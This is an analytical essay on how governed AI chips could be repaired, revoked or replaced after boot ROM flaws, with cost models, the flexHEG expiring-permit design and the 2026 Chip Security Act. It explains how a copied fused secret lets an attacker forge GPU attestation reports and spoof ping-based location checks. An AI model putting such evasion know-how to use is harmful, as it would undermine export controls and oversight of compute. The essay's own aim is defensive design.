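Nvidia already has a system for revoking the certificates used in GPU attestation. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, every Nvidia GPU has an identity key in its fuses and a certificate that identifies it as genuine. A verifier can learn whether each certificate behind an attestation report is valid, expired, invalid or revoked, and the reason for any revocation, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*. The verifier gets the current status from an online service, which Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes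 as real-time.

However, the answer may be out of date if it passes through the owner. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a system that large customers can use to store certificate statuses on their own premises, including at sites with no internet connection. A hostile owner could keep presenting a favorable status from before the revocation. To prevent this, the verifier can send a random number with its query and require the same number in the signed response. The sample query in NVIDIA's documentation omits this number, which is fine for a manual lookup but not for checking an owner who may cheat.

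Verifiers also need early warning, since they can act before a repair exists. Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack to AMD on January 6, 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until May 12. During those 126 days, cloud customers had no public warning that someone had found a working exploit for the underlying flaw, which AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without technical details. A manufacturer could at least tell the largest verifiers in confidence.

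### Why attestation fails once someone copies the key

An Nvidia GPU does not sign attestation reports with its identity key directly. It combines a secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to calculate a separate attestation key:

attestation key = *f*(fused secret, firmware measurements)

As on an OpenTitan chip, changed firmware produces a different key. That key does not match the certificate for the official firmware, so the verifier rejects the report.

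An attacker who has copied the fused secret can do this calculation on any computer. They enter the measurements of the official firmware, get the same key the chip would have if it were running that firmware, and sign any report they like. The verifier's random number doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can include it in the forged report. A valid signature then shows only that the signer knows the key, and the real chip may be running different firmware.

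Researchers demonstrated such a forgery on Intel processors in 2025, in an attack called WireTap. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that obtaining a signing key took less than $1,000 of hardware and under 45 minutes. The researchers used a forged attestation to join a blockchain project's test network, which then sent them a secret seed meant only for trusted machines. They recommended that such networks require some further permission before admitting anyone as a trusted member.

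A firmware update cannot restore trust in a chip once an attacker has copied its secret. On Milan, for example, anyone with the seed can also calculate the attestation key for the repaired firmware.

The manufacturer usually cannot tell which chips attackers have reached. Revoking only the certificates of chips proven to have been copied leaves undetected copies in use, while revoking the whole model penalizes every honest owner too. A reasonable middle course is to reject the model by default, except for chips whose history is well documented, such as those at sites that inspectors have visited. Those chips may still be vulnerable, but someone other than the owner can vouch that nobody has tampered with them.

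### What revocation does not stop

Nintendo has used a form of revocation against Switch owners for years. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is “Unstoppable”* explains that a console must get an authorization token from Nintendo before it can play online. Console hacker SciresM wrote in a post quoted by Game Developer that Nintendo can also check whether the device named in a game's signed ticket matches the certificate of the console presenting it, and ban the console if it doesn't. Game cartridges have their own certificates. SciresM expected Nintendo to notice if owners shared these certificates, partly because Nintendo links a certificate to a user account when someone redeems the game's reward points.

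Nintendo's *Error Codes* describes a console ban as permanent, but the ban covers only online services. When Nintendo banned some Switch 2 consoles in 2025, Notebookcheck reported that they still seemed to work fully offline.

Revoking an AI chip's certificate signals that others shouldn't trust it, but doesn't stop it from computing. A cloud company could lose customers who insist on attestation, while a laboratory that trains models privately on its own chips might hardly be affected. The manufacturer could stop such a chip remotely only if it had designed the chip to need regular permission to run.

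Revocation can also affect innocent users. In September 2026, Switch 2 owners in several countries reported bans they could not explain. Notebookcheck wrote that one of them had bought the console from a reputable shop two days earlier and owned no used cartridges, but a support agent blamed illegal software. Gear Live (2026) reported that some of the consoles came back online that weekend. A few owners said support staff had told them about a server error, but the only source for that explanation is the owners themselves.

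A similar mistake with AI chips could cut off a whole data center. Nvidia's system supports putting a certificate on hold, which produces a warning in the attestation result. The manufacturer should use a hold while it investigates and give owners a quick way to appeal.

### Correct production

Temkin and fail0verflow both reported the Switch flaw privately, fail0verflow in late January 2018. The flaw leaked on April 23. On July 10, 78 days later, SciresM passed on reports of new consoles that resisted the exploit, according to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). Nintendo later dated the corrected consoles to June. It could move this quickly because the fix went into fuses and needed no new silicon.

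The corrected consoles came with version 4.1 of the system software, which had a different flaw that SciresM knew how to exploit. He advised people who wanted a hackable console not to update. A manufacturer that corrects its boot ROM should therefore also install current firmware before shipping the chips.

The revised chip, Mariko, reached customers in 2019. It already had a codename when the first corrected consoles appeared, so its arrival date is weak evidence of how long a respin takes.

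Press estimates of how many vulnerable consoles Nintendo had sold by then ranged from "well over 15 million" by Shaikh, in *New Nintendo Switch Units Can’t Be Exploited via the “Fusée Gelée” Hack*, to nearly 20 million by TechRadar (2018). Nintendo's sales allow a check. GamesBeat's *Nintendo Switch has sold 19.7 million consoles, 87 million games to date* gives these totals:

- 17.79 million consoles by March 31, 2018
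- 19.67 million by June 30, 2018

If sales were steady, Nintendo had sold about 18.3 million consoles by the day of the leak. It sold another 1.4 million by the end of June, and most of those were presumably vulnerable. Old stock may have stayed in shops for longer. *Nintendo’s Earnings Rise on Continued Switch Success* (Reisinger, 2018) reports that Nintendo sold 5.07 million consoles from April to September. If all of those had the old fuses, the total would be 22.86 million. The true number is probably close to TechRadar's estimate.

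TechRadar also wrote, incorrectly, that owners could protect those consoles by installing version 5 of the system software. The exploit runs before any system software starts, so a new version does not block it. When a manufacturer announces a flaw, it should state clearly whether an update removes it, or owners may wrongly believe they are safe.

### Modification chips for corrected consoles

The fix did not keep attackers out for long. On December 28, 2019, Team Xecuter, the group that had sold an exploit for the original flaw, posted a video of its software apparently running on a Switch Lite. Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo lawsuits target Switch hackers* quotes Nintendo's complaint that the group had found a way around the protections in both the Lite and the consoles made after June 2018. Nintendo was able to preorder one of the new circumvention devices for $45.95.

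In a complaint that TorrentFreak (2020) obtained, Nintendo estimated that the SX Core and SX Lite modification chips threatened more than 35 million additional consoles, nearly twice as many as the original flaw had exposed. A manufacturer that corrects one error should therefore have outsiders attack the corrected chip too, and keep some patch space free for the flaws they find.

Nintendo sued nine online stores that sold Team Xecuter's products. In 2020, US prosecutors charged three of the group's alleged leaders (US Department of Justice, *Two Members of Notorious Videogame Piracy Group “Team Xecuter” in Custody*). One of them, Gary Bowser, was sentenced to 40 months in prison (HotHardware, *Nintendo Enemy Bowser Scores 3-Year Prison Sentence For Selling Switch Hacks*). Legal action can reduce the supply of ready-made tools, which most console owners need, but it would do less against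 a company or government that can build its own.

### Decide on replacement: a worked example

Suppose a serious boot ROM flaw becomes public halfway through the second year of an AI chip's production. This example uses figures for Nvidia's Hopper generation from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI chip sales, and makes assumptions where those figures are incomplete.

| Input | Value | Basis |
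|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped | 4 million in 36 months | Nvidia's statement about Hopper sales to October 2025, outside China |
| Price per chip | $25,000 | Nvidia's stated revenue of $100 billion, divided by 4 million |
| Production cost per chip | $6,400 | Epoch AI's estimate for the later B200, assumed to apply here |
| Service life | 54 months | Middle of Epoch AI's likely range of 3 to 6 years |
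| Rate of shipments | Constant | Assumption |
| Flaw becomes public | Month 18 | Assumption |
| Time to correct production by fuse patch | 2 months | Assumption, similar to the Switch after the leak |
| Time to correct production by respin | 9 months | Assumption |
| Cost of the respin | $50 million | Assumption |

The manufacturer ships about 111,000 chips a month. If the flaw needs a respin and shipments continue in the meantime, the number of exposed chips is:

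- delivered by month 18: 18 × 111,111 = 2 million
- delivered during the respin: 9 × 111,111 = 1 million
- total: 3 million

A fuse patch would limit the total to about 2.2 million. Stopping shipments during the respin would limit it to 2 million but delay $25 billion of sales.

Real production usually starts slowly. If monthly shipments instead grew steadily from zero, while the total stayed at 4 million, the results would be:

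| | Constant shipments | Growing shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered when the flaw becomes public | 2.00 million | 1.00 million |
| Exposed after a fuse patch | 2.22 million | 1.23 million |
| Exposed after a respin | 3.00 million | 2.25 million |

If shipments are growing and the manufacturer fixes the flaw with a respin, more than half of the exposed chips would leave the factory after it learned of the flaw. Room for a fuse patch is therefore most valuable on a chip whose sales are still rising.

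Replacing the 3 million chips from the constant case would cost:

| Share replaced | Chips | At the sale price | At production cost | Factory output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 300,000 | $7.5 billion | $1.9 billion | 2.7 months |
| All | 3 million | $75 billion | $19.2 billion | 27 months |

The respin itself, at an assumed $50 million, costs less than 3 percent of the smallest of these amounts, so the conclusion would hold even if the respin cost several times more.

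Production cost is the right measure if the factory has spare capacity. If customers are waiting for every chip, each free replacement means one fewer sale, so the cost is close to the sale price. The figures also leave out labor, lost computing time and any server parts that technicians have to replace along with the chip.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Corrected chips become available in month 27, and replacing all 3 million would take the factory's entire output until month 54, when the oldest chips would be due to retire anyway. If the manufacturer replaced none, the last exposed chip would retire in month 81, more than five years after the flaw became public.

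Replacing a tenth of the chips is more realistic, and the manufacturer should choose that tenth by risk. It should start with chips in the largest clusters of the least trusted owners, since those owners could do the most with them. If two owners are similar, the one with newer chips should come first, because newer chips would otherwise stay in use longer.

The inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI's own calculation puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion. Using that figure would raise the cost at the sale price by about a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that its totals do not subtract retired chips, so they overstate how many are still running.

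### What differs in data centers

Nintendo had no practical way to inspect its vulnerable consoles, which were in millions of homes. At 72 per rack, the most common arrangement for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the 3 million AI chips would fill about 42,000 racks. Many would belong to a few companies. Nvidia regularly reports the share of its sales that goes to one group of customers, which Epoch AI counts as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Meta. Inspectors could visit the main sites, compare serial numbers with delivery records, and seal the ports an attacker would need.

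A rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs roughly $3 million, and an owner who takes a rack out of service also loses the work it would have done, so even a cooperative owner will want to replace racks gradually. In the meantime, the owner could move sensitive work to unaffected chips.

Other owners may refuse, especially in countries that oppose the rules the chips enforce. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s, a less powerful version of Hopper for China, in 2024. If a flaw affected chips like these, the manufacturer could withhold new chips, spare parts and support, but could not make the owners open their data centers.

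A flaw that removes restrictions gives the owner a reason to keep the old chip. The manufacturer should therefore hand over a replacement only when it receives the old chip, and should check the old chip's serial number and identity key before destroying it.

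## Setting the balance for governed AI chips

The owner of a governed AI chip may refuse a repair that closes a gap in the rules. Even an honest owner may hesitate if a rival government could have written the repair. The manufacturer can overcome refusal by designing the chip to stop working unless it receives regular updates, but whoever signs those updates can then disable the chip by withholding them.

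### Updates that expire

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design called flexHEG, in which a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. The processor could block the chip unless it receives a firmware update every three months, for example. An owner could still refuse an update, but would then lose the use of the chip.

The proposal leaves the details open. One way to do it would be with a permit for each chip:

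1. The guarantee processor sends the signer a random number and the chip's identity.
2. The signer returns a signed permit that contains the number, the oldest firmware version the chip may run, and an amount of operating time.
3. The guarantee processor checks the signature, the number and its own firmware version.
4. It counts down the operating time and blocks the AI chip when none is left.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old permit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists accurate timekeeping among the requirements, but time is harder to protect because a clock needs power and the owner controls the power supply. Counting operating time avoids part of this problem, since a chip does no forbidden computing while it is switched off.

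The count also has to survive a restart. The chip could burn one fuse for each day of operation. That would take 1,825 fuses over five years, fewer than the 2,560 in the Tegra X1's patch area. The chip should burn each fuse at the start of the day's allowance, because otherwise an owner could restart it just before the burn and use the same allowance again.

Permit expiry works only if the owner can't use the flaw to disable it. An owner who can run any code on the guarantee processor can remove the countdown before the manufacturer finishes the repair. A separate circuit should therefore check the permits and block the AI chip without relying on the updatable firmware. FlexHEG similarly separates its tamper detection from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the tamper response remotely.

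### What each proposal fixes for life

FlexHEG fixes the physical parts, which are the enclosure, the tamper response and the guarantee processor's circuits. Almost everything else can change, including the rules and the interval between updates. Petrie and Aarne want the chip to accept an update only if enough parties, named in advance, have authorized it. Different kinds of updates could require approval from different parties, and an update could also change the rules for accepting later ones. Allowing updates to change those rules is risky, because a group that gained control once could remove all the other parties. Changing the list of parties should therefore require more approvals than an ordinary repair.

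Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A mistake in the fixed part of a governed chip could take about as long to disappear.

A faster option is to use the secure boot that accelerators already have. The manufacturer would release firmware that needs occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator, and auditors could make each renewal depend on evidence that the owner had followed the rules. This needs no new silicon, but it would have every weakness of the existing boot ROM, including the risk of voltage glitches that Petrie and Aarne mention. Owners could also keep the old firmware, which needs no authorization, unless the manufacturer could make them give it up.

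Petrie proposed a much more rigid design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). Each accelerator would contain thousands of independent security blocks, and each block would generate its own random number and check a signed license for that number. An attacker who disabled one block with a laser would gain little. If each block took ten minutes to defeat, 1,000 of them would take about a week, and the attacker would have to start again on the next chip.

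However, copies of a block protect only against attacks that work on one block at a time. If the blocks share a logical error or a broken signature algorithm, the same attack works on all of them. Using different block designs would reduce this risk but would give the manufacturer more permanent logic to verify.

| Proposal | Fixed for life | Changeable | What the owner must keep obtaining |
|---|---|---|---|
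| FlexHEG | Enclosure, tamper response, guarantee processor circuits | Firmware, rules, update interval, list of signers | Firmware updates |
| Licensing through existing firmware | The accelerator's current boot ROM | License checks and conditions | Licenses |
| Embedded off-switches | The security blocks and their signature checks | Contents of the license | Licenses |

### CNAS, RAND and Heim

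Think tanks had proposed similar controls before flexHEG. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Aarne, Fist and Withers propose a security module that checks whether the chip has current firmware and, where required, a valid operating license. If not, the module blocks or slows the chip. They argue that many chips already contain much of the necessary technology, but that it needs hardening before anyone relies on it against a determined owner. Aarne also worked on flexHEG, so the two proposals don't independently support expiring updates.

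*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND paper by Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues (2024), describes two controls. Offline licensing lets a chip do a limited amount of processing before it needs a new license. A "fixed set" restricts fast connections to a chosen group of chips, so an owner cannot combine many small purchases into a large cluster. It could work for years without anyone signing anything, which appeals to owners who fear being cut off. But its limits could become outdated if developers learn to train powerful models on smaller clusters.

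Lennart Heim, who worked on the RAND paper, argues in *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024) that such controls are not a complete solution and that capable adversaries may get around them. The history of boot ROMs supports him. A designer should assume that some owners will eventually break the chip's security, and plan for inspections and other controls that do not depend on the chip.

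### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia rejected built-in controls of this kind in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a hidden way to disable a chip is a vulnerability that hackers and hostile governments would exploit. He cited the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from the 1990s that let the government decrypt messages. Researchers found flaws in it. Reber accepted tools that monitor or disable a device if its owner chooses to use them. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia days earlier over alleged backdoors in the H20, so the company also had a commercial reason to reassure its customers.

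The Center for Cybersecurity Policy extends the objection to location checks in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. It expects the checks to weaken the systems that contain the chips. Supporters at the CAIS Action Fund reply that location verification protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. Their reply addresses the fear of spying, but not the risk of mistakes in the added code.

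FlexHEG proposes publishing the design so that outsiders can look for hidden controls. This responds well to the charge of secrecy, but it does not help an owner who objects to the openly declared power to stop the chip.

In its objection, Nvidia also overlooks that anyone with its signing key could already disable many accelerators. Expiring permits still add a new danger, because an attacker could stop the chips just by keeping the signer from working until the permits run out, without stealing the key or getting malicious firmware installed. A court order or a long network outage could also stop the chips by accident.

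### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, the United States had no law requiring governed AI chips, but Congress was close to acting on a more limited bill. The Chip Security Act is meant to detect advanced chips smuggled to China. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that leaders expected to release the package within days. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's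 *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

The committee's version would require exporters to use security mechanisms that could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Here, a legal attestation is a company's statement about where its chips are, not a message signed by the chip.

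*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, gives more detail, though the final bill may differ. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has been diverted. It does not require chips to be updatable. It also does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, but it does not forbid the department from considering either.

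The amendment would then have the department assess possible improvements by the end of the second year and annually for the next three. Each assessment would cover whether a method could introduce new vulnerabilities and what it would cost to defeat at scale. The department could require improved mechanisms within two years of an assessment. If the bill became law in December 2026, a requirement based on the first assessment could come as late as December 2030, when chips designed now may still be in use.

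One permitted mechanism already depends on the root of trust. In a ping-based location check, a trusted server sends a challenge and measures how long the chip takes to answer. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so an answer after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most:

(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 kilometers of cable away

The server must also verify which chip answered. If a boot ROM flaw exposed the chip's signing secret, the owner could move the chip abroad and leave a computer near the server to answer with a copy of the secret. A regulator that accepts this check should ask how the manufacturer would repair or revoke a chip whose secret has leaked, even if the law does not require that information.

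The chip industry disagrees about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia staff told him the company could track its chips. Foster said the staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

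Nvidia itself has since begun to require tracking. On November 30, it said that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The requirement is a condition of doing business with Nvidia and does not add a new lock to the chip.

Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with the license verified before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to the expiring permits in flexHEG, and lawmakers would have to decide who signs the licenses and how to repair chips with broken license checks.

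### A model of the trade-off

Comparing *p* × *r* with *q*, as for ordinary repair paths, leaves out time. A flaw that appears in a chip's first year can do more harm than one that appears just before the chip retires. A model that includes time needs five quantities, with *r* now standing for a time instead of a share:

- *a*, the yearly chance that someone finds a usable flaw in the boot ROM
- *b*, the yearly chance that someone abuses the repair path
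- *f*, the share of chips that a patch in fact repairs
- *r*, the time from the discovery of the flaw to the repair, in years
- *T*, the service life in years

The model measures harm as the time a chip spends compromised. A flaw is equally likely to appear at any point in the chip's life, so on average half the life remains. Without repairs, the expected harm is the number of flaws multiplied by the time left:

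*aT* × *T*/2 = *aT*²/2

With repairs, a share *f* of the chips is exposed for a time *r* instead of *T*/2. The repair path therefore saves:

*aT* × *f* × (*T*/2 − *r*)

The repair path also adds its own risk. If abuse lasts until the chip retires and does as much harm per year as a boot ROM flaw, the expected cost is:

*bT* × *T*/2 = *bT*²/2

Repairability wins when this cost is smaller than the saving. Dividing both sides by *T*²/2 gives:

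*b* < *a* × *f* × (1 − 2*r*/*T*)

Suppose the yearly chance of a flaw is 5 percent, patches repair 60 percent of chips after three months, and the chips last five years. The threshold is:

0.05 × 0.6 × (1 − 2 × 0.25/5) = 0.027, or 2.7 percent a year

The manufacturer should include a repair path if the chance of its being abused is below this threshold. The formula slightly understates the benefit of repair, because it counts a loss when a chip is retired before its repair arrives. Replacing the last factor with (1 − *r*/*T*)² corrects this, but raises the threshold only from 2.70 to 2.71 percent.

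The service life does not affect the threshold much either. If the chips are useful for only 2.7 years, the low end of the range that Petrie and Aarne give for frontier work, the threshold is still 2.4 percent.

The chance of a flaw matters far more and is harder to estimate. Apple's phone chips allow a rough check. Apple introduced about one generation a year, and public exploits eventually broke all nine from the A5 to the A13. Adding up the whole years each of those generations lasted, plus the years that the A14 to A19 have lasted so far, gives 71 years:

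- nine broken generations in 71 years is about 13 percent a year
- two separate exploits in 71 years is about 3 percent a year

The higher figure is closer to the risk for any one generation, but it counts checkm8 seven times. Neither figure includes exploits that companies kept private. The assumed 5 percent is therefore reasonable, though perhaps low for a chip whose owners would pay well for an exploit.

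No similar count exists for abused repair paths. A manufacturer cannot show that its risk is below 2.7 percent just because nobody has stolen its key yet. Even if the risk were 5 percent a year, a company would have a 60 percent chance of going ten years without an incident.

### Owners who refuse

The share of chips repaired depends mostly on what the owner wants. With the other values unchanged, the thresholds are:

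| Owners | Share repaired | Highest acceptable yearly chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all cooperate | 95% | 4.3% |
| Mixed | 60% | 2.7% |
| Most refuse | 30% | 1.35% |
| Nearly all refuse | 10% | 0.45% |
| All refuse | 0% | None |

The designer should calculate the threshold separately for the least trusted owners, because an average across all owners can hide the ones who matter most. If 95 percent of chips receive a repair but the other 5 percent belong to the one company that wants to evade the rules, the repair has missed the chips the regulator most needed it to reach.

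Expiring updates raise the share repaired but can lengthen the wait. Suppose the manufacturer needs two months to prepare a repair and every hostile owner then waits the full three months before installing it. The repair time becomes five months. If expiry brings the share up to 95 percent, the threshold is:

0.05 × 0.95 × (1 − 2 × 0.417/5) = 0.040, or 4.0 percent a year

That is nearly nine times the threshold if only 10 percent of the same owners install the repair voluntarily. But the 95 percent must count only chips whose expiry check still works. If most hostile owners can disable the countdown during those five months, the real share may be no higher than with voluntary repairs.

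### When one break does more harm

Abuse of the repair path may do more harm than a boot ROM flaw, because it can reach every chip over a network. If it does *k* times as much, the threshold falls by the same factor:

*b* < *a* × *f* × (1 − 2*r*/*T*) ÷ *k*

With *k* = 10, the original 2.7 percent falls to 0.27 percent, or about one incident in 370 years. Few organizations could credibly promise a rate that low with a single signing key.

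A manufacturer that can quickly undo the abuse faces a less demanding standard. If it can revoke the stolen key and restore the chips within six months, the abuse lasts half a year per chip instead of an average of two and a half years. The threshold then rises fivefold, to 13.5 percent with equal harm or 1.35 percent with *k* = 10. Spare keys and a tested recovery plan can therefore matter as much as preventing the theft. This assumes that the attacker cannot use the malicious update to block the recovery, which the altered configuration in Cisco's routers could do.

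The value of *k* also depends on who is judging. A regulator might worry most about an update that removes the rules from every chip, while an owner might worry about one that shuts down a data center or copies its models. The same calculation can give them different answers, so they should agree on which harms to count before arguing about the design.

### Three designs for a hostile owner

We can use the model to compare three ways of building the root of trust, one in each column of the table. In the first, the manufacturer fixes all of the code for life. In the second, it fixes only a small core that checks updates and enforces their expiry. In the third, it leaves all of the code changeable, including the code that checks updates. The inputs are illustrative.

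| | All fixed | Small fixed core, expiring updates | All updatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a flaw in fixed code | 5% | 1% | None |
| Yearly chance of a flaw in updatable code | None | 4% | 5% |
| Share of chips repaired | None | 95% | 10% |
| Repair time | None | 5 months | 3 months |
| Yearly chance of an abused repair path | None | 1% | 5% |
| Expected time compromised over five years | 7.5 months | 4.3 months | 14.3 months |

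For the small core, flaws in the fixed code account for 1.5 of the 4.3 months, flaws in the updatable code for about 1.3, and abuse of the repair path for 1.5. The small core remains better than fixing the whole root of trust for life as long as the yearly chance of abuse is below 3.2 percent. If abuse does ten times the harm, that limit falls to 0.32 percent.

Making everything updatable is the worst choice for governed AI chips because hostile owners refuse most repairs and can also replace the code that restrains them. The five percent figure is too favorable to this design, since an owner with administrator rights might get past the restraints immediately on a chip with no permanent check.

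If everything is fixed, nobody has to trust a signer after the chip leaves the factory, an advantage the table does not capture. Two rival states might prefer a simple permanent limit for that reason, even if it is more likely to fail. They would have to agree on the limit before production, and could not change it when AI developers found ways to do more with less computing power. The advantage disappears if the fixed design needs regular licenses, as the embedded off-switches do.

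The estimates for the small core hold only if it stays small. If designers add a USB driver and a complicated licensing protocol, the core's yearly chance of a flaw could rise from 1 percent toward the 5 percent assumed for a fully fixed design. The chip would then have the risks of both a large boot ROM and a repair path.

### Who should sign

The manufacturer knows the code best and can respond fastest, but its own government can pressure it. A regulator has a clearer legal duty to enforce the rules, but foreign owners may trust it even less, and it would need staff who can review firmware. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Chip Security Act to add work for only ten full-time employees at the Commerce Department's export control bureau. That is enough to process reports and license applications, but not to run a round-the-clock signing service.

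FlexHEG allows anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states to set the rules. In a quorum, a fixed number of signers must approve, but not necessarily all of them. Suppose each signer has a 2 percent chance per year of approving a malicious update, because of theft or coercion, and a 5 percent chance of failing to approve an urgent repair in time. If the signers fail independently, the results are:

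| Arrangement | Malicious update approved, per year | Urgent repair blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 2% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.04% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.1% |

Compared with a single signer, requiring both of two signers makes abuse rare but doubles the chance of a blocked repair. Requiring any two of three signers reduces both risks, and its 0.12 percent chance of abuse is below the 0.27 percent threshold for abuse that does ten times the harm.

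Real signers are not independent. Allied governments may act together, several organizations may buy the same model of hardware security module, and all the signers may rely on the manufacturer's description of what an update does. If there were a 0.5 percent chance each year that the manufacturer misled every signer, adding signers would never bring the annual risk below 0.5 percent. Each signer therefore needs its own engineers to build the firmware and judge whether a change is justified.

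A state that benefits from a flaw has a reason to delay its repair, so giving every state a veto is dangerous. But states may refuse to join without one. The number of signatures required could depend on the decision. A repair that leaves the rules unchanged might need two of three signatures, while a new rule or a change to the list of signers might need all three.

Routine permits have to go out on schedule to every chip, so several governments cannot review each one by hand. An automated service could sign them with its own key, which the fixed core would accept only for permits. Someone who stole the key could keep noncompliant chips running but could not install new firmware.

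### If the signatures stop

Permit signing could stop if a manufacturer goes bankrupt, a quorum splits during a war, or a fire destroys a signing center. If the remaining time on three-month permits is spread evenly at that point, a third of the chips will stop in each of the next three months. Owners who renew every month would always have at least two months left.

A longer interval gives everyone more time to recover but delays repairs on chips whose owners resist them. With two months to prepare a repair and a 95 percent share repaired, the model gives:

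| Permit interval | Longest repair time | Highest acceptable yearly chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 4.3% |
| 3 months | 5 months | 4.0% |
| 12 months | 14 months | 2.5% |

Extending the period from one month to three weakens security only slightly and gives much more protection against an interruption, but extending it to a year weakens security a good deal more.

FlexHEG would let the signers shorten or lengthen the interval as conditions change. Without a lower limit, they could shorten it to a day and then stop the chips almost immediately. The designer should put a minimum interval of perhaps one month in the fixed core, so that owners always have some time to appeal or negotiate.

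The fixed core also has to set what happens after the last permit runs out. If the chip removes all restrictions, a hostile owner can escape the rules by attacking the signers or outlasting them. If the chip stops completely, an interruption in signing could shut down hospitals and power companies that had followed every rule.

A middle course is to let a chip without a permit keep doing limited work. FlexHEG's possible baseline rules include a maximum cluster size and a list of workloads that can never be forbidden. Under a cluster limit, the chip could still run in a small group but could not join thousands of others to train a large model. Recognizing allowed workloads would require complicated permanent code, so the cluster limit is probably the safer fallback. It also gives foreign buyers some assurance that no government can make their chips worthless.

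Before the first chip ships, the signers should settle who can replace them. Two reserve organizations in different countries could hold spare keys that the chip accepts only after a permit has been expired for 30 days. The delay would give the regular signers time to recover and stop the reserves from taking over a system that still works. Someone should test the handover every year on a few real chips, because an emergency key that nobody has used may not work.
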